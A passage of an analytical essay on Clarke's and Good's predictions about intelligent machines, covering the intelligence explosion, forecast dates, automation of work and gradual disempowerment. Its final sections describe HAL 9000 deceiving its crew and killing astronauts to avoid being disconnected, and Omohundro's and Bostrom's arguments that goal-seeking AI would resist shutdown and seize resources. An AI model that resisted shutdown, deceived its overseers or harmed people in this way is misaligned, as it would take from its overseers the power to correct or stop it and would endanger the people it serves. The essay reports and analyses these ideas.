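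A bigger mistake was to count neurons rather than synapses, the junctions between them. Much of what a person has learned is stored in the synapses, which grow stronger or weaker with experience. A brain has at least 10<sup>14</sup> of them. If each synapse counts as a part, the brain has about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> parts per cubic foot, and Clarke was off by a factor of twenty thousand.

This does surprisingly little damage to his forecast. A factor of twenty thousand is only about fourteen doublings, or another 21 years at the pace of the 1970s. By about 2020 chip makers could put a hundred million transistors on a square millimetre of silicon less than a millimetre thick, which comes to more than 10<sup>15</sup> per cubic foot. (Nobody could cool a solid cubic foot of such chips, so the neurophysiologist had a point about Niagara Falls.)

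Clarke said that the equivalent of a brain "need be no bigger than a matchbox". He relied on the mathematician John von Neumann's estimate that electronic cells could be ten billion times more efficient than living ones. Electronic parts were already a million times faster than neurons, and Clarke noted that an engineer can often trade speed for size. A component that fast can do the work of a million neurons by handling each in turn, so ten thousand components could stand in for ten billion neurons.

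The trick saves processors but not memory, because the machine still has to store the strength of every synapse while it works on the others. At one byte each, 10<sup>14</sup> synapses need a hundred terabytes. Fifty of the largest memory cards for phones hold that much and fit into a matchbox. But each card delivers perhaps 200 megabytes a second, so reading through all fifty once, even in parallel, would take nearly three hours, whereas a typical synapse may be in use about once a second. The cards could therefore store the strengths of a brain's synapses but would be far too slow for a machine to think with.

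### Why matching parts does not match ability

Clarke's calculations show that lack of space would not prevent a machine from being as intelligent as a person, though he sometimes wrote as if they showed more. In 2017 the American company Nvidia began selling a graphics chip small enough to fit in a matchbox. It had 21 billion transistors, twice his figure for the neurons in a brain, but it could do nothing without a program.

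Intelligence depends on more than the number of neurons. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, a region at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. Intelligence also depends heavily on how the parts are connected and what they have learned.

Good was more careful about this than Clarke. He used the same ten billion neurons, but for the cerebral cortex alone, which by modern counts has about 16 billion. He assumed that each neuron had about a hundred dendrites, the branches that receive signals. He used these numbers only to guess what a machine would cost. He thought that programming alone might not be enough, and that engineers might have to build partly random networks resembling a brain and train them like a baby, by demonstration, reward and punishment, and later by talking. This is much closer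 to how today's systems came about than anything in Clarke's essay. Their builders start with a network whose connections have random strengths and adjust these using an enormous number of examples, most of them text.

### The chain reaction

Clarke wrote in 1961 that machine intelligence would exceed the limits of human thought once computers began to design other computers. His 1968 essay added a reason to expect this to happen fast. As soon as machines were truly intelligent, he wrote, they would rapidly improve themselves in "a kind of chain reaction". A computer generation might by then last only a few months, and after a few generations ultraintelligent machines would replace the merely intelligent ones.

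Clarke credited Good with much of the thinking. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), a research report for IBM, Good had written that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to work designing a better one. He called this process an "explosion" and said people could then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. Good thought this might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handled the situation. He thought the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings.

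In the 1962 paper, Good argued that nearly all the difficulty lies in the prehuman stage, because a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. The main problem is therefore to build a machine with "the latent intelligence of a small lizard". A machine with a baby's potential would then cost many times more but need no new principle, and a baby Newton would cost only a little more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected science to develop explosively at that point, far faster than ever before.

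He considered what might go wrong. A selfish machine might refuse to design its own replacement, so he suggested letting it improve itself, for instance by growing larger. Rival machines might come into conflict, so he wanted a single one under the control of the United Nations. If the Americans and the Russians each built one, he supposed that the machines would confer by satellite and decide to join together. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, but thought it "odds on" that it did not.

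The passage that people now quote is from Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, a paper usually dated to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. The rest takes two steps:

1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

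*The Singularity*, by the philosopher David Chalmers, treats this as the basic argument for an intelligence explosion. The first part is hard to fault, since a machine that is better than people at everything that takes thought is also better at designing machines. The word "explosion" is harder to justify, because a machine that can design a better one may not be able to keep doing so at the same rate.

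Whether the ability of self-improving machines grows without limit depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose a machine takes one year to design a successor twice as able as itself, and each later generation is again twice as able and takes half as long to design. The generations take 1, 1/2, 1/4 years and so on, so infinitely many fit into two years. Now suppose improvements become harder to find, so that the first successor is 100 per cent better, the next 50 per cent, the next 25 per cent, and so on. Ability then levels off at a little under five times its starting level, however quickly the generations follow each other.

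Neither Good nor Clarke gave an argument that the gains would not shrink. An editor of the book containing the 1962 paper added a note that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. Improvement also needs experiments, electricity and new chips, and thinking faster does not get a chip factory built sooner. Still, a group of machines well above human level could be dangerous or useful even if they improved only fivefold and then stopped.

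Clarke also quoted Marvin Minsky, a professor at MIT and one of the founders of artificial intelligence as a field. Minsky thought it unreasonable to suppose that machines would become nearly as intelligent as people and then stop. Chess bears him out, since programs drew level with the best players in the 1990s and kept on improving, and a program on an ordinary phone can now beat the world champion. Minsky would not say whether people could keep some sort of control of such machines, "assuming that we would want to". Clarke called this last phrase ominous and complained that hardly anyone who studied the social effects of computers had faced up to it. (Minsky himself later looked forward to robots as humanity's heirs.)

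### Good's claim that survival depends on the machine

Good opened his best-known paper by declaring that the survival of man depends on "the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine". Clarke repeated the claim more cautiously, saying that the survival of civilization *may* depend on it, because machines more intelligent than we are could solve all our problems. In the 1962 paper, Good had expected the machines to bring rapid progress in medicine and useful advice on politics and economics. He said this advice would be needed because the machines would eliminate disease, causing overpopulation, and do people's work, causing unemployment.

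Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Clarke quoted the line without the condition, much as he had cut "dangerous" from Wiener. Clarke then discussed the word "need" and what people would do when they no longer needed anything. Gizmodo noted in an article about Good that people who quote the passage usually leave out both the condition and the opening line about survival.

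Clarke also acknowledged the danger. He quoted Good's remark that building the machine would be playing with fire, and that fire had once helped to keep the other animals at bay. In the essay's gloomiest sentence, Clarke replied that when the machine arrives, "we may be the 'other animals'; and look what's happened to them," and he offered no answer to that prospect.

In an unpublished autobiographical note from 1998, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" should be "extinction". His former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave the note to James Barrat, who talked to her for his book *Our Final Invention* (2013).

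### The dates they gave

Clarke had said he cared about what would happen, not when, but he gave dates fairly often. In a talk at the California Institute of Technology, he said two coming events made any discussion of the future meaningless. One was contact with intelligent aliens, which might be a thousand years away. The other was the arrival of the ultraintelligent machine, which would "probably happen by the year 2001". He mentioned that Early Bird, the first commercial communications satellite, was five years old, which dates the talk to about 1970.

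That was a big change from the "Chart of the Future" in his book. A member of an American pilots' forum, tinerj, copied out part of the chart, with artificial intelligence at 2000, robots at 2020 and machine intelligence exceeding ours at 2080. (The copy may contain slips, since the post dates the book to 1960, two years too early.) If the dates are right, Clarke at first put eighty years between the first intelligent machine and the first to surpass us. By 1970 he expected the superior machine around 2000, when the chart had predicted only the first intelligent one. The obvious explanation is the chain reaction, which would shorten the gap from decades to months.

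Clarke made another forecast in a timeline of the twenty-first century, which Open Culture's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts in 2001 What the World Will Look* (2015) traces to Reader's Digest in 2001. The versions in Flashbak's *Arthur C. Clarke Predicts The World In 2100* and Kurzweil's *Arthur C. Clarke Offers His Vision of the Future* both have artificial intelligence reaching human level in 2020. From then on, Earth would have two intelligent species, one of them not biological.

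| Forecast | Who and when | Due | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Program that plays master chess | Wiener's friends, 1960 | 1970–1985 | Right: a machine called Belle earned an American master's rating in 1983 |
| Machine that passes for a person in hours of conversation | Clarke, 1961 | decades, not centuries | Partly: language models have passed tests of a few minutes |
| Explosion of machine intelligence | Good, 1962 | 1978 | Wrong |
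| A computer like HAL | Clarke, 1964–68 | 1992 | Wrong |
| Computer as world chess champion | Clarke, 1968 | eventually | Right: Deep Blue beat the champion in 1997 |
| Ultraintelligent machine | Clarke, about 1970 | probably by 2001 | Wrong |
| Artificial intelligence at human level | Clarke, 2001 | 2020 | Wrong |
| Machine intelligence exceeds ours | Clarke, book chart | 2080 | Open |

Everyone who put a year on general intelligence was too early, and the two forecasts that came true were both about chess. Good did at least call his date a guess, "for what it is worth", and he said people might have to settle for machines that were merely very useful for finding information, translating languages and writing uninspired poetry, which is a fair description of the computers of about 2020.

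In the conversation test Turing proposed, a questioner exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a machine. Clarke wanted the conversation to last hours or even days. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that people who talked for five minutes to both a human and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the program as the human 73 per cent of the time. Clarke had already given a reason not to make too much of a short chat. In 1968 he described a program called Doctor that conducted psychiatric interviews, and said that 60 per cent of its patients refused to believe they had been talking to a computer. He concluded that most conversation takes little intelligence.

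### Machines in late 2026

Machines have come much further since 2020 than in the decades when Clarke's earlier deadlines passed. In July 2025 the best system scored about 5 per cent on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems kept by the research institute Epoch AI. QbitAI (September 2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version. But results are uneven, and the ARC Prize Foundation (September 2026) gave the same model 62.7 per cent under its standard conditions on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles that people solve completely.

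METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, rates tasks by how long a skilled person would need to do them, and measures how long a task each system can manage. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports that GPT-4, from 2023, succeeded half the time on tasks of three and a half minutes. For an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the figure was at least 16 hours, and METR (May 2026) considers its own tasks unreliable beyond that length. In METR's January figures, the length has doubled about every three months since 2024, which looks rather like the pace Clarke imagined for his chain reaction.

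AI development is not yet a chain reaction in Good's sense, because people still do much of the work on each new generation. Anthropic (September 2026) estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February, but people supervised the work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. OpenAI (September 2026), in *Research acceleration*, said that its systems could do research tasks that take a skilled person a few days, while "people still set our research priorities". Help Net Security (September 2026) reported that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed human help.

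An outside test supports the same conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. If machines were already driving their own improvement, progress should also be speeding up each year. Epoch's combined index of AI ability started rising faster in 2024 but has since climbed fairly steadily, by about 14 to 16 points a year. OpenAI's target for a fully automated AI researcher is March 2028.

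## What Clarke expected to happen to people

Most of Clarke's "The Obsolescence of Man" is about machines. When he finally asked what would become of people, in the text that Arsov quotes, he suspected that the question mattered little "except, of course, to Man". He returned to it in his 1968 Playboy essay and his Caltech talk of about 1970. His answers move from a partnership with machines, to a merging of bodies with machines, to a world in which nobody has a job, but they differ on the final outcome.

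Clarke thought the first stage might be a brief "Golden Age", in which people would glory in the power of their new partners. Chess has been through something like it. After Deep Blue's victory in 1997, some players began to compete in teams with computers. In 2005 two American amateurs running three computers won a tournament open to any mixture of people and machines, in a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. Chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little or nothing in an ordinary game.

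### Bodies with machines in them

Clarke said that many people found the idea of combining with machines even more horrifying than being replaced by them. He credited the idea to J. D. Bernal, a British physicist who had published it in his twenties.

Bernal, in *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), started from the same ape-man as Clarke but took a different lesson from him. An ape who picks up a stone has added a foreign object to his body for a while. Clothes and spectacles are longer-lasting additions, and the decisive step would be to put the object inside living tissue. Bernal thought this worth doing because he regarded most of a thinking person's body as a burden. In a civilised worker, he wrote, the limbs are parasites that take nine-tenths of the energy in the food. (They cannot, since the brain alone uses about a fifth.)

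Bernal offered the rest of his forecast as a fable. A person would live for sixty to a hundred and twenty years in an ordinary body, free for dancing, poetry and love-making. Surgeons would then move the brain into a short, rigid cylinder full of fluid, where an artificial heart, lung and gut would supply it with blood. The eyes would look into an optical box connected to periscopes, telescopes and microscopes, and jointed tools like a crustacean's limbs would replace the hands. Radio links could join several brains into one compound mind, which would outlive its members because new brains would take over the memories of old ones. Eventually, synthetic parts would replace the brain cells too. Bernal thought consciousness would continue unbroken throughout, so the final creature would still be one or more people, though it contained no flesh.

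The word "cyborg" came later, from Clynes and Kline (1960), two researchers at a New York state hospital. In *Cyborgs and Space*, they compared an astronaut in a sealed cabin to a fish that tries to live on land by carrying a little water with it. They wanted to adapt the astronaut to space instead. Their example was a small pump, already implanted in rats, that could release as little as a hundredth of a millilitre of a drug under the skin each day for 200 days. With a sensor added, the pump could regulate blood pressure by adjusting the dose according to the difference between the measured pressure and the right value for conditions in space.

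Clarke made fun of Clynes and Kline's definition of a cyborg, but he quoted it without its last word, "unconsciously", which was the point of the idea. They wanted the machinery to regulate itself, as a liver does, so that the astronaut would not become a slave to the equipment that kept him alive and would be "free to explore, to create, to think, and to feel". Clarke's cyborg is a person who plugs into a spaceship, a submarine or a television network and becomes it for a time. Clarke doubted that this arrangement could last, and thought that the organic part must eventually become such a hindrance that it "has to be discarded".

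Whether the organic part of a cyborg is a hindrance depends on the cyborg's purpose. A brain would certainly slow down a machine built to win at chess or cross interstellar space. But people accept pacemakers and artificial hips in order to go on living, and a patient cannot hinder the goal of keeping that patient alive. The organic part would have to be discarded only if cyborgs competed with pure machines for something both need, or if whoever ran the combination cared only about output. Clarke did not say which he had in mind.

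In the previous chapter, he had described a gentler transition, in which people become machines instead of being discarded. He argued that a brain connected to distant sense organs by radio would not notice the separation, because a radio wave crosses three thousand miles faster than a nerve impulse travels up an arm. He was right, but only just, since both take a little under a fiftieth of a second. He imagined people outgrowing the body as they outgrow childhood, and pitying those who had not yet done so. The extraterrestrials in the novel *2001* go further. Smithsonian Magazine's *Inching Closer to Clarke's Prediction* quotes the passage in which they move "first their brains, then their thoughts alone" into machines, until they no longer build spaceships because they are spaceships.

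### A world without jobs

Clarke's fullest account of ordinary life in an automated society is the 1968 Playboy essay. He called fears about automation "both well grounded and premature", because so far it had created more work than it had destroyed. But he expected that, long before the late twenty-first century, the talents of the average person, and even of the superior one, would be as hard to sell as muscle power already was. He thought societies would then have to organise themselves around "full unemployment".

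A few workers would keep their jobs longer. Clarke found it hard to picture a robot handyman, gardener, construction worker or fisherman, because those jobs take dexterity and alertness, and the tasks are rarely the same. But he thought even these jobs were at risk, because the space programme would produce apes clever enough to do them. At Caltech he proposed a domestic servant bred from something like the chimpanzee, and supposed that it would do well until the animals formed unions.

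Clarke was not consistent about the order in which machines would replace people. He told the Caltech audience that there was already no function for manual labourers, and that clerks and executives would be next. The two accounts fit together if people who dig ditches and lift loads go first and people who mend taps in other people's houses go last, but he did not draw that distinction himself.

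He was vaguer about how people would support themselves. He mentioned a basic income from birth and Frederik Pohl's story "The Midas Plague", in which citizens must use up a quota of goods because automatic factories produce too much, but he left the practical details of the economic system to others. He did not see the end of work as a loss. He quoted the science writer Nigel Calder, who held that work was invented only ten thousand years ago, with farming, and that people would now have to "disinvent" it. Hunters, who had lived on Earth far longer than farmers, would never have called what they did work.

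Clarke worried about boredom, which he expected to replace war and hunger as mankind's greatest enemy. People would have to fill their time with sport, games, art and science. He did not think superior machines would spoil all of these, since people would keep playing chess with each other even after every grandmaster was a machine. More people play chess with each other now than before Deep Blue.

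Clarke thought humanity's survival depended on education. In 1968 he wrote that the whole human race would have to reach the "semiliteracy" of the average college graduate within fifty years to have a reasonable chance of seeing the year 2200. In 2018, about one adult in seven could not read. By the time of the Caltech talk, Clarke thought that even college graduates would be too ignorant to have a place in the society of the day after tomorrow, and he joked that the school-leaving age would have to rise to about 120.

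Clarke said that a truly educated man can never be bored, and education might well keep people from boredom. But it would not give them anything to sell to machines that know more, or any way to make the machines feed them. If the danger is that nobody needs people, education would not protect them from it.

### How many people, and beside what neighbours

Clarke linked the future of work to the size of the population. He asked what the optimum human population would be in a world run by machines, and noted that the answer could be zero. He added that mathematicians call such a solution trivial, but that this one would be far from trivial for humans.

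Clarke's own figure for the world's population was about a million. He based it on a remark by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who had told him that there was no point in having more people on Earth than one could get to know in a lifetime. Clarke put that number at 10,000 to 100,000, then made a generous allowance for waste and special talents. Getting to know 100,000 people in seventy years would mean meeting about four new people a day. Hoyle's standard is odd because it values people only as company for others and ignores what their lives are worth to themselves.

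Clarke claimed that the population could also grow to a trillion within a century, which would have required more than eight surviving children per woman for four generations. He thought reducing it would be harder, for psychological reasons, but women in more than half of the world's countries now have too few children to keep the population steady. With one child per couple, the three and a half billion people of 1968 would have shrunk to a million in about twelve generations, or some 350 years.

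Clarke wrote that if the machines decided that more than a million people amounted to an epidemic, they might order euthanasia for everyone with an IQ below 150, though he hoped this would not be necessary. It is a joke, but he seems to have calculated the cutoff, since about one and a half million people alive in 1968 would have scored at least 150 on the usual scale.

The survivors would be wanderers in mobile homes, on a planet that had mostly gone back to wilderness. The machines would live at the bottom of the sea or out in space. The two societies would be in continuous but light contact, without conflict, and people could consult everything the machines knew, though they would not understand much of it. Clarke suggested the Amish as a model, Christian farming communities that reject much modern technology yet prosper in the middle of the United States. He thought the arrangement could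 be stable for many centuries, until the machines left the solar system and people had to run their own affairs, perhaps reluctantly. The machines also leave in *Tomorrow's Explorers*.

The Amish have done as well as Clarke said, and their numbers double about every twenty years. But they depend on American law to protect their way of life. In 1965 Iowa officials tried to put Amish children on a bus to a public school, and the children ran into a cornfield. In 1972 the Supreme Court ruled that Amish parents in Wisconsin could take their children out of school after the eighth grade. Besides legal protection, the Amish have votes, sympathetic neighbours, and furniture and food that outsiders want to buy. Clarke's wanderers might have none of these. The Amish also chose to live apart, while his people end up apart because machines have surpassed them.

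### Who decides

These pictures cannot all be true, and they rest on different assumptions about who is in charge.

| Where | What happens to people | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Brain and Body", in the book | they move into machines | each person |
| "The Obsolescence of Man" | their organic part is a hindrance and drops away | nobody in particular |
| The end of the same chapter | they become pampered specimens in a planet-sized museum | the machines, as keepers |
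| Playboy, 1968 | about a million live at leisure beside the machines | people at first, later the machines |
| Caltech, about 1970 | a few million live with robot servants | people |

Clarke did not tell his readers to do anything about their obsolescence until 1968. He wrote that people should decide what their purpose was "while we still have some control over the rules", because in a few more years it would be too late. This is hard to reconcile with the book, in which the outcome happens on its own and is nothing to regret.

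Bernal had been much franker. He gave his scheme, or something like it, an even chance of happening, and expected humanity to divide. Scientists and technicians, perhaps a tenth of the population, would alter their bodies, and everybody else would enjoy peace and plenty. Psychology would let the rulers keep the masses perfectly docile under an appearance of perfect freedom. If the majority ever noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late. The altered minority might have to reduce the numbers of the others "in self-defense", or else move into space and leave the Earth as "a human zoo", so well run that its inhabitants would not know they were in one.

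Clarke's museum is very like Bernal's zoo, but Bernal said that scientists would build it. He explained that they had not yet done so because science still depended on the rest of humanity for routine workers and talented recruits, and because scientists still felt that they belonged with everyone else. He thought both obstacles would weaken with time.

### What has happened to work so far

Clarke's date for full unemployment is decades away, but the order in which he expected jobs to go, office work before gardening, can be tested now. The best data come from the United States. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records covering millions of workers up to June 2026 from ADP, the country's largest payroll company. An earlier version (2025) describes the records as monthly, one per person, and drawn from tens of thousands of firms. The paper compares "exposed"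 occupations, in which AI can do much of the work, with occupations in which it can do little.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread loss of jobs. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with that of less exposed workers of the same age. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. The 19 per cent is relative, so if jobs for the less exposed group had grown from 100 to 110, the exposed group would have fallen from 100 to about 89, and roughly half of the gap would be jobs that were never created. The researchers report that the gap has widened since they first measured it in August 2025. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, notes that other researchers have found similar effects on the hiring of young workers in the United States and Britain.

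Economists disagree about the cause. According to Fortune (2026), economists at Google blamed interest rates. The Harvard economist David Deming told OPB (*Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out, and that remote work was the more likely cause. The New York Federal Reserve found that firms are less willing to hire new graduates into jobs that people can do from home. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees, although those without are much less exposed to AI.

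In a February follow-up, Brynjolfsson and colleagues conceded that effects specific to AI might have begun as late as 2024, according to ABC News' *Is AI to blame for hiring woes faced by college graduates?* (2026). That largely answers Deming's point about timing, because something else could have caused the 2022 dip and AI the later part of the gap. Remote work also does not easily explain why the gap was still growing in 2026, long after offices had settled into their new habits. The comparison by degree is too coarse to rule out an effect in a few occupations. The best reading seems to be that AI has had a real but narrow effect on beginners, which is small next to Clarke's forecast. Conversable Economist's *The job market for recent college graduates* (2026) puts unemployment among recent graduates at only a little over 5 per cent.

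Experienced workers show no gap, which fits poorly with Clarke's view that machines would overtake the average person first and the superior one soon after. Brynjolfsson attributes this to AI having less effect on the kind of knowledge that senior workers have. A machine that does part of a job also does not always reduce the number of jobs, because firms may hire more people if the work gets cheaper and customers want a lot more of it.

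Manual trades have survived, as Clarke predicted in 1968. In 2023, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues rated American occupations by how many of their tasks a language model could speed up, and found none for stonemasons, dishwashers and motorcycle mechanics. The rating doesn't measure what robots can do. Robots have advanced too, and driverless taxis carry passengers in several cities, but gardeners and plumbers who work in one unfamiliar house after another still face little competition from machines.

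Clarke got this right for a partly wrong reason. He said such jobs need no great "data-processing power". They need an enormous amount, which people fail to notice because they see and handle things so easily. Machines did take over much repetitive physical work. About four in ten American workers were on farms in 1900, and fewer than two in a hundred are now. Machines did best where engineers could make every task the same, but language models have since made it possible to automate much office work without standardizing it first.

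### Losing influence without a fight

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, describes how people could lose control of their future even if no machine ever rebelled. It assumes that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well partly because they cannot run without them. Firms need workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, and have to keep them fairly content. Songs, stories and ideologies need people to make them and pass them on.

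Kulveit and colleagues then consider what happens as AI takes over these roles one at a time. Employers switch because machines are cheaper, and wages shrink as a share of income, so firms have less reason to make what ordinary people want. A state that draws its revenue from automated companies depends less on its citizens, as some oil-rich governments do now, and with automated police and officials it has less to fear from them. Machines write more of what people read, and increasingly read it too. Each loss makes the others worse, since rich companies can shape laws and opinions, which determine how much further automation goes. They think the result could be permanent and would then count as an existential catastrophe, even if nobody intended it and every machine did what its owner asked.

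Bernal reasoned similarly about scientists. In both cases, a group stays loyal to the rest of humanity partly because it needs them, and its loyalty becomes uncertain once that need ends.

Economists often reply that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. A lawyer who types faster than her secretary still keeps the secretary, because her own hours are worth more in court. The argument is sound, but it shows only that people will have something to do, not what they will be paid for it. If a machine can do an hour of a person's work in a moment for five cents, nobody will pay the person more than five cents for that hour. People keep decent wages only as long as machines are scarce enough to be reserved for more valuable work, or customers insist on a human being.

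Another reply is that falling wages would matter little if everybody held shares in the automated companies and could live on them. The richest tenth of American households now own nearly nine-tenths of the shares that households hold, so this would take a huge change in ownership or heavy taxation. People would also depend on courts and governments to enforce their claims, and Kulveit and colleagues expect that to be the weak point.

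The most serious objection is that people with obedient and very capable AI advisers would see this coming and vote to stop it. Pensioners are some evidence for that, since democracies treat them generously even though they do little paid work. But pensioners have votes, and everyone else expects to grow old. Nobody knows whether voting rights would last if voters had no other power over the state. The paper's argument is based on a proposed mechanism and some analogies, not a measurement, and the payroll data give no sign that the process has got far.

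Clarke left out nearly everything this dispute is about. In the introduction to *Profiles of the Future* he hoped that politics and economics would come to matter less, since adults ought to have better things to think about than power and wealth. His robots at Caltech are slaves, but he never asked who would own the factories that made them, or whose orders the cleverest robots would follow. No government in any of his versions taxes the machines, slows them down or refuses to let them hold property.

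Clarke's one political hope was that international technical bodies such as Intelsat, which ran the communications satellites, might grow until they were running the world. He told the Caltech audience that this would happen "before anyone realizes it".

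## Whether intelligent machines would be friendly

Clarke told his readers that they had "certainly nothing to fear" from the machines that would displace them, and explained why in less than a page. In the chapter as Arsov quotes it, he blamed comic strips and cheap science fiction for the idea that intelligent machines must be hostile, which he called "so absurd that it is hardly worth wasting energy to refute it". He wrote that he was almost tempted to argue that only unintelligent machines can be malevolent, and gave the example of an outboard motor that won't start.

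Clarke argued that people who picture machines as enemies are projecting their own aggressive instincts, inherited from the jungle, onto things that have none. He also claimed that "the higher the intelligence, the greater the degree of cooperativeness." He concluded that if men and machines ever went to war, men would probably start it.

These reasons are independent, but even together they do not prove that people are safe. A machine could lack aggression and still not help anyone. Machines could also cooperate mainly with one another, as Hendrycks expects.

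Some scientists still argue that intelligence need not bring aggression with it. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 2015 that people who fear AI project an "alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern machine learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019) that intelligence does not by itself create a drive to dominate. They are right that a computer has no ancestors who fought over mates or territory. But today's language models can pick up aggressive behaviour from the enormous amount of human writing they learn from, including threats, revenge and plots.

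Clarke gives less support for his claim that intelligent machines would be cooperative. The chapter only asserts it, but he gave a reason in a remark about aliens, reproduced in Testerman Sci-Fi Site's *Part 4 of Arthur C. Clarke Quotes*. He said very high intelligence would bring higher moral values because without them "intelligence is self-destructive". A species with powerful weapons and no restraint would probably destroy itself before it reached anyone else.

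Clarke argued that visitors who had survived long enough to cross space would have learned restraint. This is reasonable, but it does not apply to a new machine, which has not had to survive anything. A species that survived by showing restraint towards its own members also may not extend it to others. Clarke allowed for exceptions, such as a benevolent race that had lost its home planet, which would be dangerous because of what it needed even though it wished nobody harm.

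### HAL

Two years after the book came out, Clarke began work with Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which HAL 9000, the computer that runs the spaceship Discovery, kills four of the five astronauts on board. HAL chats with the two who are awake, Frank Poole and David Bowman, while the other three hibernate. It reports a fault in an antenna unit that turns out to be working. When it learns that it may be disconnected, it kills Poole outside the ship and then the three sleepers. Bowman survives and shuts it down.

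The film leaves HAL's reasons open. Kubrick told an interviewer in 1969 that HAL broke down emotionally because it could not face the proof that it made mistakes, as The Take's *Why Does HAL Breakdown and Become Hostile to Humans in "2001"?* reports. Clarke's novel gives a different explanation, in which HAL knows the real purpose of the voyage and has orders to hide it from Poole and Bowman. *Manacle Forged Minds*, a study of computers in science fiction, describes a growing conflict between HAL's "natural" desire to tell the truth and this command.

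In the key chapter, quoted in LitCharts' *2001*, HAL was "created innocent" but suffers something like guilt because it is "living a lie". The strain causes its mistake about the antenna. HAL then learns of the plan to disconnect it, which it sees as a kind of death, and decides to remove the source of its frustrations "without rancor" but also "without pity". In Clarke's sequel, *2010: Odyssey Two* (1982), HAL's designer reaches the same diagnosis. The builders made HAL to process information without concealing anything, but the government ordered it to conceal something, and it would no longer have to lie if the crew were dead.

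The novel and the essay agree about malice, since HAL has none. They also agree, loosely, that people start the war, because the people in the novel gave HAL contradictory orders and planned to switch it off before it attacked them. But the three men in hibernation had threatened nobody. HAL is also highly intelligent and on friendly terms with the crew, and it could have told its controllers on Earth that the secret was causing trouble. Instead it kills its crewmates, which is hard to reconcile with "nothing to fear". In an early draft of the script, the computer refused an order to cut off the oxygen of men in hibernation, citing Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids robots to harm people.

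In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, an essay from the 1990s that MIT Press later reposted, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2020) argued that a guilty mind requires purposes and beliefs, including beliefs about one's own beliefs, but not emotion, and that HAL meets these requirements. He then considered possible excuses. HAL might have been insane, or its training for the mission might have left it unable to think for itself. It might also have acted in self-defence, because it did not know that disconnection could be reversed. Self-defence might excuse its actions against Poole and Bowman, but hardly those against the sleepers. Dennett's last suggestion, which fits the sleepers better, is that if HAL believed the mission would fail without it, it was in the position of a person who cares about a mission more than anything else.

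Dennett thought the weakest point in Clarke's story was that HAL is supposed to be incapable of error. A program that handles hard problems has to take shortcuts that skip some possibilities, so it will sometimes be wrong. He quoted Turing, who said in the 1940s that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. This is also a problem for the essay, because intelligent machines that make mistakes will make some of them about people.

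Readers still argue about what kind of character HAL is. K. J. Khan, in Reactor's *HAL Is Not an Evil Robot* (2026), calls it amoral, a machine that cares only about completing its mission. A reader, Christopher L. Bennett, replied that Clarke describes HAL with words like guilt, integrity and conscience, and that an amoral machine would have lied without any trouble. Khan conceded that HAL has some moral sense, but pointed out that it agonises over a lie and has no qualms about killing. Khan's revised reading seems the best one, since HAL values honesty to an extreme degree but places very little value on human life, which should have mattered more.

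By 1968, Clarke was less calm about intelligent machines in his nonfiction. In a Playboy essay published eight months after *2001: A Space Odyssey* opened, he called the thinking machine the dream "most fraught with promise and peril".

### Harm without malice

Later writers on AI risk accepted that machines would not hate people, but argued that this offered little protection. Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, began *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) with the example of a robot built only to win chess games. If the robot can plan ahead, it has a reason to prevent anyone from switching it off, because it cannot win games while it is off. It also has a reason to get more computing power, which would help it play better, and to protect its goal, because a new one would mean fewer wins. These aims can arise without being programmed and do not depend on animal instincts.

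The philosopher Nick Bostrom made two claims about this question in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence, by which he means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, can be combined with almost any final goal. His standard example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, including survival, keeping their goals unchanged, better technology and more resources. For example, a machine built to make paperclips and one built to prove theorems could both use the world's power stations.

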